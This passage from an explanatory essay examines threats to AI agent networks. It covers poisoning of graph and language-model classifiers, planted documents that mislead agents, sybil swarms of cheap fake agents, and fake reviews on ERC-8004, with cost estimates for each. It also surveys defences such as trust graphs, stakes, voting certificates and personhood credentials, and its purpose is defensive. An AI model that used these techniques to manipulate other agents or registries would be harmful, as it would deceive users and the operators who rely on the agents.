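Added nodes hardly affected the language models that read text, but rewriting existing nodes lowered their accuracy by about a fifth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because adding a node changes the surroundings of existing nodes but not their text, which a language model can still use. Earlier work fits this explanation. *TrustGLM* (2025) found that models were more vulnerable to changes in whichever they relied on more, the text or the links between nodes. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) tested models in which a language model only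 prepares the features and a graph neural network makes the decision, and found that changed text had limited effect on several of them. *PEANUT* (2026) found that added nodes did more harm to networks that depended more on averaging over close neighbours.

The 0.7 percent figure is easy to overrate. Zhang and colleagues tuned the added nodes to mislead a graph neural network, not a language model, and then showed the same nodes to every model. The figure is also an average across models with different results. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B rose slightly under the attack, while that of Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, fell by 7.8 percent. All the models that read the graph as text are very small by current standards.

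Pruning dissimilar links did not reliably help in these tests either. Zhang and colleagues tried it on two graphs, only against attacks that added and deleted links, and it sometimes reduced accuracy even without an attack. Their models were labelling graphs that were not in their training data, and a fixed similarity cut-off may not suit a new graph.

### How much of this applies to agent networks

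Like a node in a graph, the purchasing assistant takes in what its neighbours supply. The graph results apply to it only to the extent that influence spreads in the same way, newcomers can choose their content just as freely, and the assistant combines what it receives similarly.

In a graph, influence runs along links, and the adversary decides where its new nodes attach. In an agent network, the assistant chooses which agents to ask, so a new agent first has to get the assistant's attention through its agent card or a place in an index. This restricts the adversary more than most graph experiments do. But a planted document can reach every agent that searches the store, including agents that never exchange a message with the adversary. A diagram of which agents message each other would miss this path, so an operator who wants to use the graph results needs to include documents and tools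 as nodes too.

Newcomers to an agent network can choose their content at least as freely as the injected nodes in the experiments. An injected node shows the same features to all its neighbours, while an agent can write a different reply to each one. Readable text had weak results in Lei and colleagues' tests, but this is little reason to expect it to fail against the assistant. The text in those tests had to push an average of numbers in a harmful direction, which ordinary sentences do badly, while a message to the assistant only has to be believed.

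The comparison is weakest in how the two systems combine inputs. A graph neural network applies the same weights to every neighbour, and the first theorem of Chen and colleagues depends on a fixed, linear rule of this kind. A language model has no such rule, and the weight it gives a reply can depend on the wording, the order of the replies and its training, and may change when the company switches models. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that adding agents does more damage than altering them.

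Added nodes had little effect on the language models in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but those models were labelling a node whose own text they could read, so they may not be as safe in other settings. The assistant is in a similar position when it has a laptop's data sheet and asks other agents for a second opinion. When it asks five strangers about a reseller it has never used, their replies are its only evidence. That is closer to the tests with rewritten text, in which the same models lost about a fifth of their accuracy. This comparison is an analogy, and experiments on how opinions spread among language-model agents are better evidence.

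Defences based on resemblance are a poor fit for agent networks. The assistant consults resellers, other buyers and a review service because they know different things, so the one reply that contradicts the rest may be an honest warning. A filter for unusual replies would drop that warning and accept a false agent's reply if it matched the others.

The voting certificates are more promising, because an operator can supply the fixed rule that language models lack. The company could group the agents it consults by web domain, have the assistant's model make a separate recommendation from each group, and use ordinary software to count the votes. Each new agent would then influence only one vote, however persuasive it was. Researchers have built similar certificates for document retrieval. The company would pay for more model calls, and the model could no longer notice when agents in different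 groups contradict each other.

The groups would also have to be properly separate. Li and colleagues' method keeps an added node's information in one version of the graph. If a false agent can use messages or a shared memory to persuade honest agents in other groups before the vote, one addition may change several votes and the guarantee fails.

Even with separate groups, a certificate holds only up to a stated number of additions. The researcher sets that number in an experiment, but on an open network, a company that can tolerate eight false agents is safe only if no attacker can afford to add a ninth, and registering another web domain costs very little.

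## Why one actor can pass for many

Giving each web domain one vote protects the purchasing assistant only if different domains belong to different people. John Douceur of Microsoft Research examined this kind of condition in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files and run calculations for one another. He argued that without a central authority to certify newcomers, a participant in a large open network has no practical way to tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different actors. A sybil is one of several identities that a single actor controls and presents as independent.

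### Entities and identities

In Douceur's model, an entity is a real participant, such as a reseller with its computers. An identity is the name by which others recognise a participant across messages. An honest entity presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present as many as others will accept. The assistant sees only messages, so it has to guess which entities are behind the identities.

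An agent's identity is typically a fingerprint of its public key, and the key is a number that others use to check the agent's digital signatures. Nobody else can produce those signatures, so the assistant can be sure that the agent it hears from today is the one it dealt with last month. But the key's holder can make another key in a fraction of a second, and nothing in the two keys shows that they have the same owner. The signed agent cards of the A2A protocol have the same weakness.

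The model assumes that every message arrives within a known time and that nobody can block the network by flooding it. Both assumptions favor the defender. Real networks are less reliable, so a test that fails in the model is unlikely to work in a real network.

### Why redundancy needs distinct participants

Many open systems guard against strangers who may be dishonest by giving several of them the same job, such as storing copies of a file or checking a calculation. Suppose one operator in ten is dishonest and the assistant has three agents check a price. All three agents will be dishonest about once in a thousand times if separate operators run them, but once in ten times if one operator runs all three.

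Majority votes have the same weakness, since a single firm can outvote nine honest agents by adding ten of its own under separate identities.

More elaborate voting protocols depend on distinct participants too. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how loyal generals can agree on a plan when traitors among them send different messages to different people. Suppose a commander orders the first of two lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the commander or the second lieutenant is a traitor, and the first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who received the order to retreat has to retreat, so a disloyal commander can split the two. The paper extends this argument to larger groups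 and shows that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, which means that fewer than one third can be traitors.

The protocol assumes that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. Four participants can tolerate one traitor, but if the traitor joins again under a second name, there are two traitors among five participants, and the protocol would need seven participants to tolerate them.

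Signatures remove the one-third limit, since a lieutenant can no longer misreport an order that the commander signed. They ensure that honest participants all reach the same decision, but that decision can still be bad. If the participants decide by majority vote, an actor who holds most of the keys chooses the result.

### Four limits on testing strangers

Without an authority, the assistant can either test newcomers itself or rely on participants it has already accepted. Two strangers can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone. Douceur describes such tests for three resources. The tester can accept only replies that arrive within a short time, ask each identity to store a large amount of unique data, or give each identity a puzzle that takes many attempts to solve but one step to check. He then proves four limits on what these tests can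 achieve.

An identity test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an actor with 50 times that participant's resources can pass it 50 times and present 50 identities. A well-designed test can limit the actor to 50 identities, but no fewer.

Even that ceiling disappears if the tests run one after another. A computer can solve a puzzle for one identity on Monday, another for a second identity on Tuesday, and so on indefinitely. Any registry that accepts agents as they arrive has this problem. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data, but they take up most of an honest participant's storage for as long as they last.

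Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers makes the problem worse. Suppose the assistant accepts any newcomer that ten accepted identities vouch for. An actor with ten times the minimum resources can pass the direct test ten times, then use those ten identities to vouch for any number of others. Reid and colleagues describe the same pattern in a reputation system for agents, where three identities of one agent report good dealings with a fourth.

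The last result applies even to an actor with the minimum resources. Suppose 1,000 honest participants each choose when to test newcomers, and a newcomer again needs ten participants to vouch for it. The actor can divide the 1,000 into 100 groups of ten and use the same computer to present a new identity to each group in turn, passing one group's tests before moving to the next. It ends up with 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest participants. To prevent this, all 1,000 participants would have to run their tests at the same time.

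These multiples apply directly to voting systems. If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of faulty identities and each faulty entity can hold g of them, Douceur puts the tolerable fraction of faulty entities at φ/g. With a limit of one third and ten identities each, that is one thirtieth. The rule is slightly cautious because false identities also increase the total. Among 300 participants, ten dishonest ones with ten identities each would hold 100 of 390 identities, or about 26 percent. The exact limit is one dishonest participant in 21, who would hold 10 of 30 identities. A system designed to survive dishonesty by almost a third of its members therefore fails when about one in twenty is dishonest, with ten identities each.

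### Authorities in disguise

Douceur's argument does not apply where an authority ensures that each entity has only one identity, and many systems that appear to have no authority implicitly rely on one. He cites a storage system that names each computer partly by its internet address and so depends on ICANN, which coordinates those addresses. Another identifies machines by keys built into their hardware and depends on the company behind that scheme. Such arrangements may stop sybils, but the authority can change its practices for unrelated reasons. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, for instance, would have removed much of the central allocation that the storage system relied on.

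Agent networks rely on hidden authorities too. A2A cards depend on the domain name system, and the official MCP Registry depends on either that system or GitHub. Neither limits how many names one actor can hold. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, lists among its threats an adversary who runs a swarm of distinct agents, each with a valid identity, so checking their credentials one by one would find nothing wrong.

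Some online platforms try to limit accounts by requiring a phone number, so they implicitly rely on phone companies to vouch for identity. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index its researchers use to track the cost of getting around this check on more than 500 platforms. The cheapest fake verifications cost 8 US cents, as Min (2025) reported in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*. The Jerusalem Post put the typical price of a throwaway number at under 30 cents, so a thousand would cost less than $300. These prices are for social media and commercial sites, so they are only a rough guide to how well the same check would work for a registry of agents.

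A stricter authority could issue one credential per person or firm, and other defences look for sybils in the pattern of trust links between participants, but both approaches have their own drawbacks.

### What a thousand agents cost

Resource tests would work better if all participants had similar resources. Douceur thought this unrealistic in 2002, when the relevant resources were computing power, storage and network capacity. An agent also needs a language model, but its operator can rent one by the token (about three quarters of a word).

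Anthropic's *Pricing* page works through a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5, a large model, with 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output. The total is $0.705, including $0.08 for hosting. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page. At those rates, the same amount of text costs

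50,000 × $0.10/1,000,000 + 15,000 × $0.50/1,000,000 = $0.0125,

or $0.0925 with hosting. A thousand such agents would cost $92.50 an hour, and $80 of that is hosting, which an operator could avoid by running the agents' software on its own machines.

Giving an opinion takes much less work than an hour of coding. If each reply about a laptop used 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, a thousand replies would cost 35 cents. A small model is probably good enough for this, and small models have become much cheaper. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, notes that the price per token is a tenth of the previous version's price a year earlier. The new model splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens, so the price of processing that text fell to about an eighth.

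Testing all the agents at once, as Douceur's second result requires, would also fail to reveal that one actor runs them all. In September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page listed a limit of 2,500 simultaneous requests to its V4 Flash model. One actor could therefore have a thousand agents answer a hard question competently at the same moment.

A registry could make its test more expensive, but honest newcomers would pay more too. A $5 fee would raise the price of a thousand identities to $5,000. That might deter someone who wants to influence one order of forty laptops, but not someone who expects to influence thousands of orders. The premise of unequal resources therefore holds at least as well for agents as it did for the computers Douceur had in mind.

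### Honest agents that share a model

Suppose an authority did guarantee that the nine agents the assistant consults belong to nine honest firms. The agents might still all be wrong at once if the firms use the same language model. Voting protocols usually assume that participants fail independently, so their designers recommend different software and different administrators for each machine.

Copies of one model make errors that are far from independent. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model observed the same teammate. For the Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 3.5 times as often.

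Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent for random guesses among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

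Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much such correlation reduces the value of extra opinions. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applies it to reports from AI agents. If m reports are equally accurate and each pair has error correlation ρ, they contain as much information as

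m_eff = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent reports. With ρ = 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models can be worth more than 1/ρ, or 1.3. With ρ = 0.2, three human forecasters are worth about 2.1, and the ceiling is 5. The formula is exact only for errors that follow a bell curve and are all equally correlated, so these values are approximate.

Sharing a model matters less when the agents have different evidence. Bara had a small model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue, then combined the estimates as if they were independent to produce a range that should have contained the true figure 95 percent of the time. With one estimate, the range contained the true figure 94.0 percent of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range became far too narrow and contained it 26.3 percent of the time. With sixteen estimates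 from sixteen separate memos, all read by the same model, the range contained it 92.7 percent of the time. Nine resellers whose agents run on one model can therefore still be useful to the assistant if each agent reports its own firm's delivery records.

Sybils also differ from correlated honest agents in that their operator chooses the question and the wrong answer, while honest agents go wrong wherever their model is weak. An attacker may still be able to exploit that weakness. A planted document that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead other copies that read it, and could push more than a third of the participants into error without the attacker adding any false identities.

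The assistant therefore needs to know both how many separate actors control the replies and how much separate evidence supports them. If nine honest firms have all read the same review, their replies together provide little more than one piece of evidence. A manufacturer with ten test laboratories has plenty of evidence, but all of it comes from one actor with an interest in the sale.

Bara proves that the replies alone cannot show how much evidence they provide. Suppose two reports are each right 70 percent of the time, and yes and no are equally likely at the start. If both say yes, the assistant reads the same words whether the second report is independent or a copy of the first. But the probability of yes is 70 percent if it is a copy and 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5 percent, if the two are independent.

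Comparing the wording of reports is a poor substitute for knowing their sources. Bara tested a filter that groups similar reports and counts each group once. Changing how the reports were written shifted the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by only 0.04. Provenance records could identify the sources, but a dishonest sender can falsify them, and even truthful records can miss a source that two documents share.

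## Ways to limit false identities

The purchasing assistant cannot tell from the replies it receives how many actors wrote them. To limit sybils, it has to tie each identity to something that one actor cannot easily multiply. Designers have tried official documents, money, personal trust, payment records and human bodies. Most of these methods let some sybils in but limit their number or influence. That can be enough for a voting protocol that works as long as fewer than a third of its members are dishonest.

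### Certification by an authority

An authority can check each applicant's documents and issue one credential per person or firm. If the authority makes no mistakes and nobody lends out a credential, every actor has exactly one identity. No decentralised method offers as strong a guarantee.

Such an authority is hard to find. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) points out that users around the world may not agree on one body to trust, that a single authority is a bottleneck and an obvious target, and that demands for sensitive documents or payment may drive people away. One person can also own several companies, so an authority that checks only whether each company exists would let that person into the assistant's poll several times. It would also have to find out who controls each company.

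### Fees and deposits

A registry can charge for each identity instead of checking documents. Fees work best against a participant who cheats and then returns under a new name. Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016) models this with a repeated game in which two honest traders earn 1 each per round, and a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2. A trader who cheats every round under a new name therefore earns an extra 1 each time. An entry fee slightly above 1 removes that gain if traders care almost as much about the next round as about this one.

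Setting a fee that deters a sybil attack is harder, because the fee has to exceed what each extra identity is worth to the attacker, and that value varies enormously. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents registered on public blockchains under the ERC-8004 standard. On one of these blockchains, Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments. A $5 fee would be about seven times that amount, yet too low to protect large orders. The paper therefore recommends that the cost of influencing a score rise with the value that depends on that score.

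A stake, meaning a deposit that its owner loses for misbehaving, separates honest and dishonest participants better than a fee. Suppose each agent's owner deposits $100 for a year and could otherwise earn 5 percent interest. An honest owner gives up $5, while a dishonest owner with a 30 percent chance of losing the deposit expects to give up about $35. But somebody has to prove the misbehaviour, which is feasible when a reseller takes payment and ships nothing, but much harder when an agent gives a misleading opinion of a laptop.

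Tests of computing power have the weaknesses that Douceur identified. CAPTCHAs and other puzzles that only people are meant to be able to solve were already weak in 2008, when Yu and colleagues noted that an attacker could get other people to solve them.

### Trust between people who know each other

SybilGuard relies on personal trust, which is harder to multiply than accounts. Its graph links two participants only if their owners know each other well, for example as colleagues or relatives. An attacker can create any number of sybils and link them to one another, but each link to an honest participant, called an attack edge, requires deceiving a real person. If a million sybils connect to the honest participants through ten attack edges, those ten links form a bottleneck.

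SybilGuard uses random routes to exploit the bottleneck. Each participant randomly pairs every incoming link with an outgoing link and keeps the pairs fixed, so routes that arrive by the same link always leave by the same link. Two routes that follow a link in the same direction therefore share the rest of their path. An honest participant, the verifier, accepts a newcomer if their routes cross and the newcomer has registered its key at the crossing.

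Routes from two honest participants usually cross if the routes are long enough. Among n participants, two routes that each visit about √n random participants will probably have one in common, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Neighbouring steps on a route are not independent, so each route needs about √n·log n steps to visit that many random participants.

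A sybil's route can reach an honest verifier's route only through an attack edge. All routes that enter through the same attack edge follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. If routes have w steps, at most w different routes can enter through each attack edge, and each can register only one sybil. With g attack edges, the verifier accepts at most g·w sybils, no matter how many exist.

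In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues reduced the limit by replacing each long route with many short ones. Each route has about log n steps, and only its last link counts. If there are m links among honest participants, each participant needs about √m routes for two of them to share a last link. A short route is less likely to cross an attack edge. With a million honest participants, 1,000 attack edges and 15 steps, a route that starts from a random honest participant has at most a 1.5 percent chance of crossing one (1,000 × 15/1,000,000).

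A few of the verifier's routes will still end among sybils, where the attacker can fake matches. The verifier therefore counts how many newcomers it has accepted through each route, and rejects more through any route whose count is far above the average.

The table compares the two protocols. The figures come from simulations with a million honest participants, except for the formulas and the multiplication for 1,000 attack edges.

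| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils accepted per attack edge, as n grows | order of √n·log n | order of log n |
| Sybils accepted per attack edge in the simulation | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Total with 1,000 attack edges | about 2 million | about 10,000 |
| Attack edges needed for sybils to outnumber honest participants | 500 | nearly 100,000 |
| Attack edges beyond which the limit fails | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |

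With 1,000 attack edges, SybilGuard could therefore admit two sybils for every honest participant, while under SybilLimit sybils would make up about 1 percent of participants. If a voting protocol fails when a third of its members are dishonest, an attacker would need 250 attack edges to defeat SybilGuard and about 50,000 to defeat SybilLimit. Yu and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this type can do much better than SybilLimit, because an attacker can always get a constant number of sybils accepted per attack edge.

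### Where trust graphs fall short

Both guarantees assume that the honest part of the graph is fast mixing, meaning that a random walk of about log n steps can end almost anywhere, regardless of where it started. Yu and colleagues tested this on real networks from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science papers, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses*, by Liu, Gao and colleagues, cites later measurements by Mohaisen and others, which found that mixing takes longer than the protocols' designers expected because real networks contain many small communities.

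Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods and found that all four in effect rank participants by how well they are connected to a trusted starting point. The methods therefore find the community around that point. An honest community elsewhere in the graph, with few links to the first, can look just like a group of sybils.

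In one experiment, researchers attached 256 sybils (false identities) to a network of 512 honest participants by 40 random links. They gradually rearranged the links among the honest participants until these formed two communities joined by only five links. As the division grew sharper, all four methods tested became little better than guessing at detecting sybils. Across eight real networks, accuracy was also lower where community structure was stronger, with a correlation of −0.81.

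These results are consistent with the guarantees in the table. In the eight real networks, the attacker had fewer than two sybils per attack edge, which is within the limit of about ten that SybilLimit allows. The experiments show that the methods identify individual sybils poorly and may reject honest outsiders.

Where the attacker places its attack edges also matters. When Viswanath and colleagues let the attacker place the same number of links close to the trusted starting point in a network of Facebook users, the methods ranked sybils above honest participants. For the purchasing assistant, ten links to its closest suppliers could help an attacker more than a hundred links to strangers.

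Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who keeps replacing its sybils can eventually get an unlimited number accepted by SybilLimit at once, because the protocol's designers analysed a graph that stays the same. The paper also describes evidence that trust links were easy to get on two large platforms, RenRen and Twitter. One proposed remedy counts only links with regular two-way conversation. In 2015, producing such conversation required people or elaborate chatbots, but a small language model can now do it very cheaply. Conversation alone is therefore no longer good evidence of trust, and a link between two agents is weaker evidence than a link between colleagues who have met.

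Some methods limit the harm sybils can do without trying to identify them. In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues describe credit networks, where each participant grants its neighbours a limited amount of credit. To send a message or make a purchase, a participant needs a path to the other party with enough credit on every link. An attacker whose three links to honest participants carry 2, 2 and 6 credits can spend 10 credits with them, however many identities it creates, because credit between its own identities does not raise that total. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a similar limit for payments between agents, so that extra sybils cannot raise the amount that honest agents put at risk.

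Credit networks don't need all honest participants to form one tight community, but they do need enough credit to circulate. Liu and colleagues found that attackers can stop honest users from acting in two such systems by using up credit.

### Reputation that extra identities cannot raise

A reputation system combines participants' opinions of one another into scores. Suppose three established resellers praise a fourth, H, and an attacker creates three identities that praise a fourth, D. A symmetric reputation function depends only on the pattern of praise, not on participants' names. Both groups have the same pattern, so D scores as highly as H.

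The attacker can extend this trick by copying as much of the network as it needs. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric function can stop participants from improving their rank with sybils. According to Loiseau's lectures, this holds even if a participant can add only one extra identity. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, is symmetric, so it has this weakness.

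An asymmetric function avoids the problem by starting from a particular agent. One such function is maximum flow, which treats trust like water in pipes. Suppose the purchasing assistant trusts a review service with 5 units, and the review service trusts one of the attacker's identities with 2. However strongly the attacker's identities praise D, no more than 2 units can reach D. If the assistant trusts H's three supporters with 3 units each, and each passes all of it to H, H scores 9.

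Cheng and Friedman showed that when maximum flow is used to score trust, sybils cannot raise their owner's score but can raise its rank. Suppose the assistant trusts reseller V with 2 units, V trusts reseller W with 2, and 1 more unit of trust reaches W by another route. W scores 3 and V scores 2. If V moves its trust in W to a second identity that nobody trusts, W's score falls to 1 and V overtakes it with its own score still at 2.

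Ranking by the single shortest path of trust from the assistant prevents this as well. The shortest path to anyone ranked above V cannot run through V, so V cannot lengthen it. However, this ranking ignores how many independent supporters a reseller has, so ten good references count no more than the best one.

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, applied maximum flow to real payments between agents. Their data covered 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days through x402, a payment system for software. Anduin rates an unfamiliar provider for a buyer by finding other customers who have paid both that provider and one the buyer has already paid. An attacker can create such customers, but they must spend real money at honest providers. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker who spends m dollars there can raise its own provider's rating to at most m, regardless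 of the number of sybils.

They tested three versions on 813 buyers who later chose a new provider. The strictest version was hard to manipulate but ranked the buyer's actual choice first only 4.8 percent of the time, because many providers tied for the top score. A looser version ranked it first 22.8 percent of the time, almost the same as the 23.2 percent for a simple count of customers in common. An attacker could reach first place for all 813 buyers for $358 under the simple count, but had to spend $8,259 under the looser version, about 20 percent of everything those buyers had spent.

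The true cost may be lower, because the attacker receives the services it buys from honest providers and could use or resell them. The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider, but a provider could gather honest customers by giving good service for a few months and then start cheating. Targeting one valuable buyer is also cheaper, since reaching first place for the largest buyer cost $291, or 2.3 percent of that buyer's spending.

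A buyer with no payment history gets no ratings. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites an older result by Friedman and Resnick on the same difficulty, which is that participants have to distrust newcomers, including honest ones, when new names are easy to get.

### Rules that give no reward for extra names

Another approach is to let people use as many names as they like, but choose rules under which extra names bring no benefit. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) called such a rule false-name-proof. Majority voting is not false-name-proof, because each extra name gives its owner another vote.

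When votes are free and there are two options, the most responsive rule that passes picks an option outright only if everyone votes for it, and otherwise decides by a fair coin toss. A voter who prefers reseller A gains nothing by adding a sybil, because the voter's first vote has already ruled out a unanimous vote for B. The rule does this by giving a single dissenter as much influence as all the other voters together. If nine of the assistant's ten advisers prefer A and one prefers B, each reseller has an even chance.

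If extra votes cost money, the voting rule can depend on the size of the lead. Suppose each extra vote costs c dollars and winning is worth v dollars to the voter. Each vote of lead can then raise the leader's chance of winning by up to c/v without making extra votes profitable. If winning is worth $1,000 and an extra identity costs 8 cents, the price of the cheapest fake verifications, each vote can add 0.008 percentage points, and moving from an even chance to certainty takes a lead of 6,250 votes. The result of a poll of ten agents is therefore still almost a coin toss. In a very large election, a real majority will usually have a lead that large, and the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

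Auctions have a similar problem. Suppose a seller offers forty laptops and forty docking stations under the Clarke rule. The rule accepts the combination of bids with the highest total and charges each winner the loss it causes the other bidders by taking part. An honest firm bids $50,000 for the whole lot. A rival values the lot at $40,000, so it would lose if it bid that amount under one name. If it instead bids $50,000 for the laptops under one name and $50,000 for the docking stations under another, the two bids together beat the honest firm's.

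The rival also pays nothing. Without its first name, the remaining bidders could reach a total value of at most $50,000. With its first name present, its second name still gets $50,000 of value, so the first name causes the others no loss and the rule charges it nothing. The same calculation applies to the second name.

Lesca, Todo and Yokoo, in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice*, explain that in auctions of several goods, no false-name-proof rule can always allocate the goods where they are worth most if bidders must never lose by taking part.

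Checking a few identities can avoid some of this cost. Conitzer, in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposes checking whether selected groups of bids or votes came from different participants, and discarding some if they did not. In the laptop auction, the seller could check only the two winning names. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, consider combining mechanism design with limited checks the most promising approach, because organisations that want many users are reluctant to impose heavy checks on them all.

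### One credential per person

Some schemes limit identities by tying them to people's bodies, which are difficult to duplicate. At a "pseudonym party", people gather in several places at the same hour, and each receives one token. Nobody can attend two gatherings at once, so the scheme meets the need for simultaneous testing that follows from Douceur's results. It requires no documents, but people must attend in person regularly.

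In 2024, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a more convenient version called a personhood credential. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder can prove to an online service that they have a valid credential without revealing their name or which credential it is. The holder's software derives a different pseudonym for each service. A registry can recognise someone who tries to open a second account, but it cannot link that person to an account at another registry, even if the two registries and the issuer share their records.

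The privacy protection is strong in theory, but it covers only the use of the credential. The issuer still has to check that nobody applies twice, which may mean keeping documents or scans of faces or eyes. A service could also demand a name along with the proof. Adler and colleagues discuss the power issuers could acquire and the risk that people who lack documents or cannot use the technology would lose access to services.

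Rental is the most direct threat to the guarantee. A person who has little use for a credential can rent it out, and the privacy protection then makes misuse harder to trace because nobody can see that one renter is using a thousand people's credentials. If each rental cost $20, a thousand identities would cost $20,000, far more than a thousand throwaway phone numbers. Requiring holders to confirm their presence regularly would raise the price but also inconvenience honest holders. One person may also legitimately hold several credentials if several issuers operate separately. A personhood credential is therefore best seen as a way to make identities scarce and expensive. The exact limit depends on how many issuers a registry accepts.

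### When one principal runs many agents

Personhood credentials distinguish people from software, but the assistant deals with software. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that proofs of personhood do not work for AI agents, because an operator can copy an agent's capabilities at almost no cost. It suggests that a new definition of uniqueness might use deposits, statements from operators, or fingerprints of the underlying model. Fingerprints look weakest, because honest firms often use the same model and one actor can easily use several.

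A company may have good reasons to run fifty agents. One might handle returns and another negotiate prices. A rule of one agent per firm would prevent this without making the firm any more honest. It makes more sense to count principals, the people or companies that agents act for. Reid and colleagues describe binding each agent to its principal, with one root credential per person, and disregarding endorsements of an agent from others with the same principal. For example, if one person runs four agents and three of them praise the fourth, that praise doesn't count.

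The same idea works for votes. Suppose the assistant receives twelve replies about a laptop, seven favourable ones from a manufacturer's agents and five unfavourable ones from five other firms. The laptop wins by seven to five if the assistant counts one vote per agent, but loses by five to one if it counts one vote per principal. If the manufacturer's agents disagreed, the assistant could give each of the seven a weight of one seventh.

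Binding agents to their principals also makes punishment last, because a principal that cheats through one agent cannot start afresh with another. This works with personhood credentials if a person uses the same credential to authorise each agent, so that a registry lists them all under one pseudonym. But using a different pseudonym at each registry, which protects privacy, would also prevent the assistant from recognising that agents in two registries belong to the same principal. Companies would need a separate credential that identifies who controls them. No credential can show that two principals have secretly agreed to praise each other.

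Who should count as the principal depends on whose views the agents express. If a platform runs agents for ten thousand customers and the agents express the customers' own views, each customer should count separately. A registry that lists the platform as the owner would give all of them a single vote. That would be correct only if the platform decides what the agents recommend.

### Agent identity standards in 2026

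Current practice is far from counting principals. The ERC-8004 standard, which went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, gives each agent a public identity and lets others leave feedback about it. By mid-May, more than 170,000 agents had registered on the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues examined, but only 3 to 15 percent of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file with a working service address.

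An owner can sell an agent's identity, and buyers can look up its past feedback, so a good reputation may pass to someone who did nothing to earn it. Ownership on Ethereum was also concentrated, with 1 percent of the owners' accounts holding 58.5 percent of the agents. Xiong and colleagues attribute this partly to platforms that register agents in bulk. The concentration therefore doesn't mean that most agents are sybils, but it does make an account a poor proxy for a principal.

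The standard's one built-in protection forbids owners and their authorised operators from rating their own agents. The rule applies to accounts, so an owner can get around it by opening another account. Most feedback also lacks evidence that the reviewer used the agent. On all three blockchains, at least 98.7 percent of the records contained neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, a single record costing $0.0027 was enough to move the median agent's score past 90 out of 100.

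Xiong and colleagues estimated how many reviewers were working together by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base as coordinated. A shared source of funds is imperfect evidence, because one service may fund accounts for unrelated customers. But many of the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which independent customers would be unlikely to do. Without the flagged feedback, 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base would have no feedback.

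Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each account, either by grouping accounts that share a funder or by requiring proof of identity. Grouping accounts is possible now, although an attacker who knows about it can pay to hide the shared funder. Proof of identity requires an issuer that can tell principals apart, and *Toward Web 4.0* concludes that no current standard guarantees that agents count as distinct entities. A2A's signed agent cards and the official MCP Registry's name checks don't guarantee this either.

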